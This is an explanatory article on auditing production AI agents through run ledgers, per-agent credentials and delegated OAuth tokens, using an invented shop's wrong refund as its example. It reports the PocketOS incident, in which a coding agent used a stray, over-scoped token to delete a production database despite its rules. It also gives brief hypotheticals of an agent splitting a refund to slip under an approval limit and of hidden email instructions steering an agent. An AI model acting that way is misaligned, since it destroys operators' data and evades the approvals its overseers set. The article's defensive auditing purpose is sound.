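# Auditing AI agents in production with run ledgers and per-agent credentials

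## Why agent actions are hard to trace

An AI agent is an AI model with instructions and tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Organisations use agents to change records, spend money and call outside services, often with nobody watching each step. Auditing an agent means working out afterwards what it did, with whose permission, and whether it kept to the rules. To make this possible, an organisation must give each agent its own credential beforehand, so that the agent's requests can be identified in other systems' logs. It must also keep a run ledger, which is a durable, searchable record of what its agents did and of the identity and permissions they used.

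### One wrong refund

In an invented example, Dana, who works in customer support at an online shop, asks the shop's refunds agent to refund a customer who has returned a £30 kettle. The agent is running version 14, where a version is a fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, settings and permission policy. It may refund up to £100 without approval. A few minutes later the customer receives £80, the price of the whole order. The accounts team finds the error at the end of the month.

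To issue a refund, the agent has to present a credential to the payment service. A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity or right of access, such as an API key (a secret string sent with each request), a token or a certificate. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. The shop set up its credential years ago for a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Three programs now share it: the refunds agent, a nightly job that refunds cancelled orders, and a returns program in the warehouse. Its scope has to be wide enough for all three.

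The accounts team opens the payment log, which probably contains fields like those in Stripe's *The Refund object*, the technical reference for refunds at a large payment company. It lists the amount, currency, original charge, time, status and reason. The caller can choose among three reasons (duplicate, fraudulent, requested by customer), and Stripe generates a fourth itself when a charge expires before anyone has collected it. One field can identify an outside application that created the refund through Stripe's platform product, but it may be empty even when such an application was involved. No built-in field holds the name of the employee who asked, the agent or the task. A shop can record these in a free-form metadata field if it plans to do so beforehand.

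The log of incoming requests adds a little information. According to Stripe's *View API request logs*, staff can filter requests by date, status, endpoint, error, IP address and whether the request came from the web dashboard or a program. All three of the shop's programs would fall under "program", and they probably share an IP address if they run on one server.

The team has a line for £80 at 14:07 on 3 November, marked "requested by customer" and "succeeded". From this, the team can tell that the money left and when, but not which of the three programs sent the request, whether Dana typed £30 or £80, what the agent looked up first, or whether version 14 was running that afternoon. If the team suspects the agent, it can cut off the agent's access at the payment service only by revoking the shared credential, which also stops the nightly job and the warehouse program.

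*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. When asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, 43% named a shared or generic service account, 31% a human user's identity and 36% a dedicated identity for the agent. The answers overlap because one organisation may use several of these. Only 32% could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, which is too strong, since that group includes everyone whose answer fell short of "very clearly". 69% agreed (25% strongly) that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator. Aembit, a company that sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey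 and helped write the questions. The figure for shared accounts is probably more reliable than those for distinguishing or tracing actions, because it concerns how people have set up their systems rather than how confident they feel.

### How an agent differs from a scheduled program

Like an AI agent, a nightly refund job spends money with nobody watching, but it is easy to audit. It reads the list of cancelled orders and refunds each one, so anyone who has the code and the list can work out what it must have done, even if the log is gone.

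That reasoning fails with an agent. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its trigger to its end. During a run the agent makes tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a database query or a payment. The developers supply the goal and the tools, and the model chooses the sequence of calls. On Monday the refunds agent may look up the order, read the returns policy and pay. Given a similar request on Tuesday, it may check the customer's history first and never open the policy. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because a model's output is partly random and because its context and surroundings change. Running version 14 again with Dana's message might therefore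 produce a correct £30 refund, and the shop would learn little about what happened on 3 November, so the evidence has to come from records made at the time.

Retries make an agent's actions even harder to trace. If a payment request times out, an ordinary program follows its code and usually sends the same request again, but an agent may resend it, change the amount or try a different tool. Two refunds on one order could come from a mishandled retry or from two separate requests, and the payment log looks the same in both cases.

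An agent may also start other agents. Suppose the refunds agent uses a second agent to look up what a customer returned, and the second agent wrongly reports the whole order. The £80 payment is then reasonable given the information the refunds agent received. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which planning, retrieval and execution agents approve a payment together and the outcome is wrong. Investigators struggle to find the component or design choice at fault because each agent has only a limited part in the decision and the logs are fragmented.

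Recording everything does not solve this by itself. Long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with much repetition, and the same agencies warn that useful signals are hard to extract from them. It therefore helps to keep two separate kinds of record. A trace records one run step by step, and engineers keep it mainly for debugging. The run ledger covers every run, including its actions and the identity and permissions it used, in a form that an auditor can search. A ledger entry may point to the trace for detail.

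### Five questions for an auditor

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the aim, means that an auditor can establish whether the system followed policy and who must answer for any breach. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The shop's problem is auditability, because without enough evidence from November, even an excellent auditor hired in December might not be able to establish what happened.

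Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor must answer five questions to reach a defensible verdict: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

A list of actions alone may not be enough to establish even what happened. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, nobody can reconstruct the action. The shop's payment log records the payment well but contains nothing about the order lookup that came before it.

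Context covers retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents. The paper's example is an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. In the shop, an agent might attempt a £120 refund, hit the approval limit, and then split it into payments of £80 and £40 that each look ordinary on their own.

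On compliance, the paper covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a record against such a rule can show that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, the shop's payment log records the amount of a £150 refund but has no field for approval, so nobody can tell from that log whether the refund broke the shop's limit. The paper does not cover vaguer rules, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

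Responsibility usually runs along a chain from a user through one or more agents and tools to an outside service, perhaps with a human approval in between. Logs tend to preserve only the last link. The other four questions also depend on whether the evidence can be trusted, because an auditor who cannot rule out later edits to the record cannot rely on the answers.

The paper defines a verdict as having five parts and derives one question from each, which is why the list has five questions. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the list is complete, and it does not yet include a full audit of a deployed system based on these questions. The list is still useful as a checklist because a system can pass any four of the questions and fail the fifth.

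### Why the ledger and the credential need each other

The run ledger helps answer all five questions, but it needs support from other sources for the last two. A per-agent credential, which only one agent may use, provides much of that support but helps little with the first three.

| Question | What the run ledger contributes | What a per-agent credential contributes |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The run's tool calls, including lookups and failed attempts that never reached the payment service | A way to pick out the agent's requests in the payment service's log |
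| In what context? | The trigger, the order of steps, retries, approvals, any agents started | Almost nothing |
| Did it comply with policy? | The amount, the approval, the agent version and its limits | The scope, which shows what the payment service would have allowed |
| Who was responsible? | Dana's request, tied to the run | Evidence from outside the ledger of which agent's credential made the payment |
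| Can the evidence be trusted? | Only as much as its protection against editing allows | A link to a second record, which the shop's agent cannot rewrite |

Suppose the shop builds a ledger but keeps the shared account. If the ledger shows version 14 requesting an £80 refund at 14:07 and the payment log shows an £80 refund at 14:07, the two entries very likely match. But a refund with no ledger entry could be routine work by the warehouse program or come from an agent run that the ledger missed, and the team can't tell which because both programs use the same account. The team therefore can't test the ledger for gaps, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that the agent didn't issue the refund.

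Now suppose the shop gave the refunds agent a separate credential but kept no ledger. The payment log would show that the £80 refund was made under that agent's credential, and the shop could revoke the credential without affecting the other two programs. But the shop still would not know that Dana had asked for £30. A credential also doesn't prove who used it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an intruder with a stolen key acts under a trusted identity, and that logs of such actions can look legitimate. If the shop has both a ledger and a separate credential, it can look for payments made under the agent's credential that match no run in the ledger. Such a payment means either that the ledger has a gap or that someone else used the key, and both are worth investigating.

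Tracing an action back to Dana takes separate work. Nian and colleagues examined a tool from their own group that intercepts an agent's calls and records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Even these records identified only the program that made the call and its session, not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

### Who has to keep the records

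Few organisations build the whole system themselves, so each is responsible for the parts it controls. The agent's developers have to build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters and outputs, results, and traces of the model's reasoning, including how it split up the goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its choice. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The deployer, here the shop, adapts the logging to its own setting, protects the logs against tampering, and sets up the monitoring and alerts that its incident response will depend on. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that passes work from one agent to another) is responsible for keeping their records coherent, even when the agents belong to different organisations.

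If a shop buys its agent and the vendor's software discards rejected plans, no setting on the shop's side will recover them, so the shop should ask about logging before signing the contract.

### From proposals to practice

The idea of pairing identity with logs dates back to at least January 2024, when Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents*: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier could be as simple as an extra request header. They expected both the deployer and the tool provider to keep logs, since the deployer's would show how the tool affected the agent and the provider's would show what the tool had done. They also saw sub-agents as a problem, because there was no way to determine when an agent had created one. They stopped short of calling for immediate adoption, partly because of the privacy risk that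 logs of an agent running a person's errands would also record much of what that person does.

In June of that year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that an identifier should point to an individual instance, roughly one chat session, rather than the product as a whole, much as a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747. Two sessions with the same system can behave differently because of their instructions, an attack or a malfunction. The researchers considered existing mechanisms too coarse. API tokens usually identify a user or device and do not carry over between services, user accounts distinguish only users, and any attacker can copy an AI system's name into a request. The researchers also suggested linking each new instance's identifier to that of the instance that created it, which would help an investigator trace the second agent in the shop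 back to the first.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) was more willing to build on existing tools, and noted that API keys and OAuth tokens (OAuth is a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account) could help attribute incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have since told developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and to keep a registry of trusted agents. Standards are less settled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes agent identification as a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One session dealt specifically with tracing agents' use of delegation and their interactions, but it was a "Birds of a Feather" session, where participants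 explore a subject before any formal working group takes it on. Flanagan notes that much of the discussion concerned problems of authentication, delegation and accountability that the standards community has worked on for decades. The shop can therefore start with ordinary tools, by taking its refunds agent off the shared account.

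## Giving each agent its own credential

To move the refunds agent off the shared account, the shop has to list its agents, name an owner for each, decide exactly what gets an identity, issue the credential, limit its scope, rotate it (replace it at intervals) and eventually revoke it. If the shop doesn't list its agents before issuing keys, nobody will know a year later which keys it can safely revoke.

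### How common shared credentials are

Many organisations are in the shop's position. In 2026 Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives how they handle agents. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that three in ten let agents use the credentials of ordinary API clients, while about a third give each agent its own identity. About four in ten have not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents.

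Pogorelec gives the three in ten as a share of respondents in general, and only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. If both figures have the same base, some respondents who reported shared credentials must have been describing test agents or a policy for future ones.

Among companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. Yet the API-first companies were also more likely to keep an inventory of agents, name owners and give every agent its own identity. They run many more agents, so a company may well have a sound policy for some and let the rest share credentials. Postman's researchers caution that this is only a correlation, and that the API-first respondents lean towards executives and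 directors, who may not know what their teams do every day.

Postman has a commercial interest in its survey's result because it sells Passport, a product that controls agents' access to APIs. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026) presents Passport as a cure for "credential sprawl". The Cloud Security Alliance survey had a similar sponsor. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures can't be meaningfully averaged, but both suggest that credential sharing is common.

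### Listing the agents and naming owners

Fewer than a quarter of Postman's respondents keep a list of the agents they run. The shop can compile one by looking for the things every agent needs: a key for a model provider, somewhere to run, and access to at least one target system, meaning a system the agent reads or changes. The payment service's list of active keys is a good place to start, because it may include programs that everyone at the shop has forgotten.

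The list should also cover coding assistants on developers' machines. They seldom appear on a list of production software, but they can often read any credential that a developer has saved in a file. Each entry needs the agent's name and purpose, its current version, the target systems it uses, its owner, and an identifier for each of its credentials, but should not include the secrets themselves.

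The owner should be a named person with a deputy. The owner approves the scope, receives warnings about unusual use and decides when to revoke the credential. For the refunds agent, the customer support manager is probably a better choice than the developer who built it, since the manager already answers for refunds. Dana uses the agent but does not own it. If the manager leaves, the shop should name a successor before closing the manager's account, so that the agent does not keep spending money with nobody in charge of it.

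### Choosing what gets an identity

"One credential per agent" doesn't specify what counts as one agent. The shop could give an identity to the refunds agent as a type, to version 14 of it, or to each instance (one copy of the software running on one server).

| Level of identity | What an auditor can distinguish in the payment log | What still looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | The refunds agent from the nightly job | Versions 13 and 14 of the refunds agent |
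| Agent version | Version 14 from version 13 | Two copies of version 14 running at once |
| Running instance | One copy of version 14 from another | Two runs that the same copy handled |

Suppose the shop suspects that version 14 of its refunds agent misreads partial returns. If all versions share one identity, the accounts team can list the agent's November payments, but has to use dates to work out which version made each one. Dates can't distinguish the versions if the shop ran 13 and 14 side by side for a week. If each version has its own identity, the team can filter the payment log by version, and it can revoke version 14's credential while version 13 takes over the work.

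Instance identities help most when something goes wrong on one machine. If an intruder takes over one of three servers, the shop can cut off that server's copy of the agent and still trust the payments from the other two. In 2024, Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for narrower instances, each roughly one chat session. A server process may handle hundreds of sessions, so its credential would not distinguish Dana's request from one that a colleague made a minute later. To tell them apart, the shop has to send a run identifier with each refund, for example in the payment service's metadata field.

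If staff create keys by hand, the most detailed scheme they can manage is roughly one key for each version of an agent that spends money. For agents that only read harmless data, one identity per agent type is enough. Giving each running instance its own identity becomes practical once software issues the credentials automatically.

An agent started by another agent also needs its own credential. The second agent in the earlier example, which looks up what a customer returned, should have one for reading the order database and none for the payment service. If it uses the refunds agent's credential instead, its lookups will appear in the database log under the refunds agent's name.

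### Why a model provider's key cannot show who made a refund

Most agents already have their own key for the model provider. This key identifies the agent only to that provider, so it is not a full per-agent credential, though people sometimes mistake it for one.

When Dana asks for a refund, the agent's software sends the request to the model provider with the model key. The model replies with a proposed tool call, such as an £80 refund on a particular order. The software then sends a second request to the payment service with the payment credential. The provider's records cover only the first exchange, so they may contain the proposal but cannot show whether the software carried it out, blocked it, or sent it twice after a timeout. The payment service never receives the model key, so the key cannot appear in its log.

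The warehouse program can also issue a refund without calling a model. If it shares a payment account with the agent, even a complete record of the agent's model calls would not show whether the agent or the program made the £80 payment. Model calls under the agent's key at 14:06 would show that the agent was active just before the refund, which is useful but circumstantial evidence that the agent issued it.

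The model key does help a company track costs. *Agentic AI Governance*, a post by OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers' models, recommends a separate key for each agent workflow so that a company can tell which agent overspent. A customer can give each key a daily spending limit and a list of permitted models, and can log the model, the number of tokens (the small units of text providers use to measure usage), the delay and the cost of each request. In OpenRouter's example, an agent runs up a $200 bill in one night by repeating a failed request and moving to a costlier model.

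A limit on model spending does not limit refunds, though. An agent could pay out £10,000 in refunds while using a few pounds' worth of model calls. OpenRouter, which sells these controls, leaves the customer's application to decide whether an agent may refund a payment. The shop therefore needs a model key to attribute model spending and a separate payment credential to attribute refunds.

### Static keys, short-lived tokens and workload identities

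Next the shop has to issue the payment credential. The simplest option is a static API key, a string that works until somebody revokes it. An administrator can create one in a few minutes, and almost every outside service accepts them. But anyone who copies the string can use it.

A short-lived token expires by itself, often within an hour. The agent proves its identity to a token service, receives a token and later asks for another. If someone steals a credential at a random moment in its life and nobody notices, a key replaced every 90 days will work for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes. This advantage disappears if the thief also obtains whatever the agent uses to prove its identity to the token service, which in simple set-ups is another static secret.

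Cryptographic workload identities can remove that stored secret. A workload is a running piece of software, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying one. An administrator first registers a name for the refunds agent, made up of the organisation's domain and a path such as "agents/refunds/v14". The registration also includes facts that identify the agent, such as the software image it runs from. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a helper program on the same machine. The helper uses the operating system to identify the requesting process and compares it with the registration. If they match, the agent receives a certificate and a private key, or a signed token. The helper renews these before they expire.

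With the certificate, the agent can prove to another system that it holds the private key without sending the key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. SPIFFE's signed tokens give less protection, since whoever copies one can use it until it expires. Copies of version 14 would normally share one SPIFFE name, although each can have its own certificate. To tell the copies apart, an auditor needs the target system to log the certificate's serial number as well as the name.

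| | Static API key | Short-lived token | SPIFFE certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A copy works until someone revokes the key | A copy works until the token expires | A thief also needs the private key, and the certificate soon expires |
| Rotation | A person or a script replaces it | The agent fetches a new one automatically | The helper renews it automatically |
| Effort | Very little for one key, more with every key added | Moderate, since the shop needs a token service | High at first, since the shop needs a signing authority, helpers and registrations |
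| Attribution | Whoever holds the key | The identity named in the token | The workload that matched the registration |

None of these options shows that the agent did what Dana wanted. If a customer hides instructions to issue a refund in an email and the agent follows them, the refund still carries a valid credential.

A payment company is also unlikely to accept the shop's SPIFFE certificates. The shop could route the agent's calls through a gateway, a service that can check and record them. The gateway would verify the agent's certificate and make the payment with a static key that the agent never receives. It should hold a different key for each agent, because with a single key the payment log would again list the same client for every refund.

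### Agent identities on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* covers most of these choices on one platform. Google offers four ways for a hosted agent to authenticate. The most direct, "agent identity", lets an administrator grant permissions to the agent itself. Google still labelled this option a preview in July 2026.

An agent can also run under a service account, with access to everything the account can reach. If the developers do not supply an account, Google uses a default one whose name includes the cloud project's number but nothing that identifies the agent. Two agents in the same project would then appear under the same account, which is the problem the shop started with. Giving the refunds agent a custom service account that no other agent uses avoids this.

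For services that require an API key, Google keeps the key in its Secret Manager, where several agents can share it. Administrators can label each key with the agent it belongs to, which helps them find the key but does not stop other agents from using it. The remaining method, an OAuth client, is for agents that need a user's consent to act for that user. Its client ID identifies a single agent to Google's OAuth servers, but an agent that runs on several platforms needs a separate ID for each, so an auditor may find the same agent under more than one ID.

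On this platform, the shop would probably use agent identity or a custom service account for the order database, and a stored API key for the outside payment service. An administrator grants access by opening the permissions page, finding the agent's principal (the identity to which permissions attach) and adding a role (a named set of permissions). Removing the role withdraws the access. Google recommends its console or command-line tool for occasional changes, and Terraform, which keeps settings in text files, for managing permissions through code. If the shop keeps the history of those files, an auditor can see who changed the agent's permissions and when.

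### NIST's work on agent identity

An identity from one cloud provider is of little use to a service that doesn't recognise it, which is one reason for common standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far built on existing methods. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a proposed project to apply identity standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to software and AI agents. In August, Fisher (2026) and Ryan Galluzzo argued in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post, that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation. Neither the proposal nor the blog post is a standard, so an auditor cannot yet certify the shop's agent identities against either.

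The lack of a standard matters most when agents from different organisations meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure its recommended controls depend on. It also distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. The shop has the simpler, single-organisation kind, so it can choose its agents' names and enforce them on its own systems. If a supplier's agent starts requesting refunds, the two companies will have to agree on what its name means and who vouches for it.

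### Limiting the scope

The shop can work out the scope from the tool calls that version 14 needs. The agent reads an order, reads the returns policy and creates a refund. Its payment credential therefore needs permission to look up charges and refund them, but not to change bank details or send money to suppliers. The credential should also not allow the agent to create new credentials, because the agent could then give itself a wider scope.

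A scope usually covers operations and resources, but seldom amounts. If the payment service cannot restrict a key to refunds of up to £100, the shop has to enforce the limit in its own refund software or in a gateway. The shop should also record every scope change with its date, since an auditor in December needs to know what the credential allowed on 3 November.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database because a token had far too wide a scope. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and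 tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent looked for a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. A single request using the token deleted the production volume and, as far as PocketOS could then tell, the backups.

Railway confirms the central facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the API accepted the request because the token was valid, as it would have for any script. The token had access to the whole account, the widest level Railway offers. Railway later recovered the data. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers can now reverse deletions made through the API for 48 hours, as they already could on the dashboard.

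Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which a customer can narrow further to one environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments and resources, but may be right about operations. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where they work, and only the OAuth option, meant for outside applications, comes with detailed permissions. A token for the staging environment would have protected the database. But PocketOS wanted to manage web domains, presumably in production, and a production token might still have let the agent delete the volume.

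A separate credential for the coding agent would not have prevented the deletion either if the agent could still read the file containing the wider token. The shop should therefore search the machines and code its agents work on and remove any credentials it finds there. It also should not rely on written instructions to the model. Crane reports that the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. A log that identified callers by token would also have misled an auditor, because it would have attributed the deletion to web domain management.

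### Rotating and revoking the credential

To rotate a key on most services, a person has had to log in to a dashboard, click "regenerate" and copy the new value by hand. When a service replaces the old key immediately, the agent fails until somebody installs the new one, which gives staff a good reason to put off rotating keys. Lane (2026), in *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age*, calls for services to let software rotate keys instead.

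If the payment service allows two active keys, the shop can avoid the interruption. It creates a second key with the same scope, switches the refunds agent to it, and watches the payment log until requests with the old key stop. Then it revokes the old key. The shop records both key identifiers and their dates of use in its list of agents, because an auditor will otherwise take them for two different programs. Besides rotating the key on a schedule, the shop should replace it whenever someone who has seen it leaves or it suspects a leak.

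Only 9% of Postman's respondents have a process for retiring an agent. The main step in retiring one is to revoke its credential at the system that accepts it. On Google Cloud, removing the agent's role ends its access to Google's resources, but its key for an outside payment service still works. Deleting that key from Secret Manager removes only the stored copy, and the payment service still accepts the key from anyone who has another copy. After revoking a key, the shop should send a harmless test request with it and check that the service refuses the request.

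If the shop stops issuing tokens to a misbehaving agent, the agent may still be able to use its current short-lived token until it expires, because many systems check only the signature and expiry time. With one-hour tokens, the agent could keep making refunds for most of an hour. The shop should therefore also be able to remove the agent's permissions at the target system or block it at a gateway.

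The shop has to keep an agent's entry in the list of agents for as long as it keeps the payment log, because the log will still refer to the agent's old key after the credential is retired. For the same reason, the shop should never reuse a retired agent's name.

### The cost of managing more secrets

Giving each agent its own identity can multiply the number of secrets a company has to store, rotate and protect. If a company has 20 agents that each use four outside services, it needs four keys when the agents share one per service, but 80 when each agent has its own. Rotating them every quarter then means 320 replacements a year instead of 16. Any key can be leaked or forgotten, so a company that manages four keys carefully may well be safer than one that has lost track of 80.

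The comparison makes shared keys look somewhat better than they are. When the company rotates a shared key, it has to switch all 20 agents at about the same time, and any agent it misses stops working. Central storage makes this easier, but it also makes separate keys easier to manage. If a shared key leaks, the company has to either stop 20 agents or leave the thief's access open while it prepares a replacement.

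Workload identities weaken the objection further, because a company can add them without storing a new secret for each one. It registers each agent once, and software does the renewals. This works only for systems that accept workload identities, and many outside services still require a static key. Lane's proposal would help most with those services, since a script could then handle the 320 replacements.

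A company can also introduce separate credentials in stages, but agents that spend money, change records or read personal data should get theirs first. A few agents that only read public web pages could share one for some time without much harm. The invented shop has a single agent that issues refunds, so it needs one new payment key and can put off SPIFFE until it has enough agents to justify the work. It should still rotate the old shared key once the agent has switched to the new one, because copies may remain in the agent's settings or on a developer's machine.

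## Recording whose authority an agent used

The refunds agent now has its own payment key, so the payment log shows which program made a refund. The log still doesn't show that Dana asked for the refund, or whether the agent used Dana's permission or its own. That affects who must answer for the £80. If the agent used Dana's permission, the shop has to find out what Dana asked for and was allowed to do. If it used its own, the manager who approved the agent's scope has more to explain.

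### Own authority, impersonation and delegation

Suppose the shop sends all refunds through its own gateway, which logs each one before calling the payment company. Dana's request could leave any of these lines, depending on how the shop set up the agent:

| How the agent acts | Line in the gateway's log |
|---|---|
| Under its own authority | `14:07 refund.create order=4417 amount=80.00 subject=refunds-agent-v14` |
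| By impersonating Dana | `14:07 refund.create order=4417 amount=80.00 subject=dana` |
| For Dana, by delegation | `14:07 refund.create order=4417 amount=80.00 subject=dana actor=refunds-agent-v14` |

An agent acts under its own authority when the shop has given it the right to make refunds no matter who asks. The first line is accurate, but an auditor would need the run ledger to find out that Dana was involved.

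The agent impersonates Dana when it uses a credential that identifies only Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the party it impersonates within the rights the credential covers. Those rights can be narrow, such as a single refund in the next ten minutes. But if Dana denies making the £80 refund, nobody can tell from the second line whether the denial is true.

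Under delegation, a user lends an agent some of their rights and the agent keeps its own identity, so the log records both names. Microsoft's *Audit Layer*, a design for recording agents' actions, has separate fields for the agent and the human user.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, argues that agents should act under authority delegated by users instead of impersonating them. Services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so investigators can't tell which of them acted. Agents that control a web browser are the hardest case, because they click the same buttons as the user and bypass the controls that services place on requests from programs.

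Agents still impersonate users partly because many outside services can't record an agent's identity alongside the user's. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes a partial remedy, in which a company stores users' tokens for services such as Google in a central vault and logs each time an agent retrieves one. Google's log would still list the user, but an investigator could compare the time of a file download with the times of the retrievals. A match is weak evidence if the user was working in Google Drive at the same time. Auth0, which sells such a vault, acknowledges that it does not fully close the audit gap.

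### How token exchange works

In a token exchange, a program presents one or more tokens to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a different one. The shop could use it for delegation as follows:

1. Dana signs in to the support application, which receives a token identifying Dana. When Dana asks for a refund, the application passes this token to the agent's software, which keeps it out of the text that the model reads.
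2. The agent's software obtains a second token, which identifies the refunds agent.
3. It sends both to the authorization server. Dana's goes in a field called `subject_token`, for the party on whose behalf the agent is acting, and the agent's goes in `actor_token`. The request also names the gateway as the place where the agent will use the new token, and asks for permission to create refunds.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can carry a `may_act` entry that names the agent, or the server can consult a policy of its own.
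5. The server returns a new token and normally its lifetime in seconds. If it has granted a different scope from the one requested, it must state the scope too.
6. The agent's software presents the new token to the gateway, which checks it, logs both names and makes the payment.

An organization can use token exchange and still get impersonation. The actor token is optional, and without it the server cannot produce a delegated token. Even when the agent sends an actor token, the server's configuration determines whether the resulting token contains both identities. An auditor should therefore decode a real token from the running system rather than rely on a claim that the organization "uses RFC 8693".

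The standard also lets each organisation decide whether a program must prove its identity to exchange a token. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### Reading a delegated token

The token for Dana's refund might look like this once decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent-v14" },
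  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "iat": 1793714760,
  "exp": 1793715060
}
```

Each entry is a "claim". The issuer, `iss`, is the shop's authorization server, whose signature (not shown) lets the gateway detect changes to the token. The subject, `sub`, is Dana. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the refunds agent as the party using Dana's authority.

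The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The server issued this token at 14:06 on 3 November 2026, and it expires at 14:11. If Dana signs out at 14:08, the token normally still works for another three minutes, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to Dana's original token. Renewing that token doesn't extend the new one either. For a long task, the agent's software should request the new token just before the refund instead of at the start of the run.

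The audience, `aud`, is the intended recipient. If the agent sends this token to the order database, the database should reject it. An agent can ask for a token that works at several services, but the request then covers every scope at every service. Two scopes at two services make four combinations, and the shop may have meant to allow only two.

The scope here lets the agent create refunds, and the gateway enforces the £100 limit. The token is evidence that the agent had authority to make a refund for Dana, but it does not record whether Dana typed £30 or £80. Evidence of the instruction has to come from the run ledger.

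### Combining the user's limits with the agent's

The gateway can now identify two parties, whose permissions may differ. The safest default is to allow only what both are permitted to do. Jones and colleagues don't prescribe this rule, but they require the recipient to base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, which is enough information to apply the rule.

Suppose Dana may refund up to £250, but only on orders from the UK site. The agent serves every country and may refund up to £100 without approval. If Dana asks it for a £150 refund on a UK order, the agent has to get approval because the amount exceeds its own limit, even though Dana could make that refund by hand. If Dana asks for a £40 refund on an Irish order, the gateway should refuse because Dana may only refund UK orders, even though the agent could make the same refund for a colleague on the Irish team.

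If the gateway checked only the agent's permissions, Dana could use the agent to refund Irish orders. If it checked only Dana's permissions, a customer who hid instructions in an email could get the agent to pay out £250.

Overlap is occasionally too strict. The shop may want the agent to check a customer's fraud score, which Dana is not allowed to see, and to tell Dana only whether the refund can go ahead. The agent should make that lookup under its own authority, and the log should show that it did. The developers then have to keep the score out of the agent's reply.

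Agents that serve several people at once are harder to handle. If Dana and an Irish colleague both instruct an agent in a shared chat channel, a single subject cannot represent them both. South found no widely used protocol for this and recommends matching an agent's access to the permissions of the people who will read its output. The agent should therefore not post anything in the shared channel that some members are not allowed to see.

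### Passing work to a second agent

The refunds agent uses a second agent to look up what a customer returned. The easiest way to give this lookup agent access to the order database is to share the refunds agent's token, but the database would then log `subject=dana actor=refunds-agent-v14` for the lookup agent's queries. When the shop investigated why the agents thought the customer had returned the whole order, it would start with the wrong agent. The lookup agent would also have the token's other rights, perhaps including the right to make refunds.

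Checking the audience should prevent this, because the order database should reject a token meant for the gateway. But the check is useless if someone requested one token for both services to save time.

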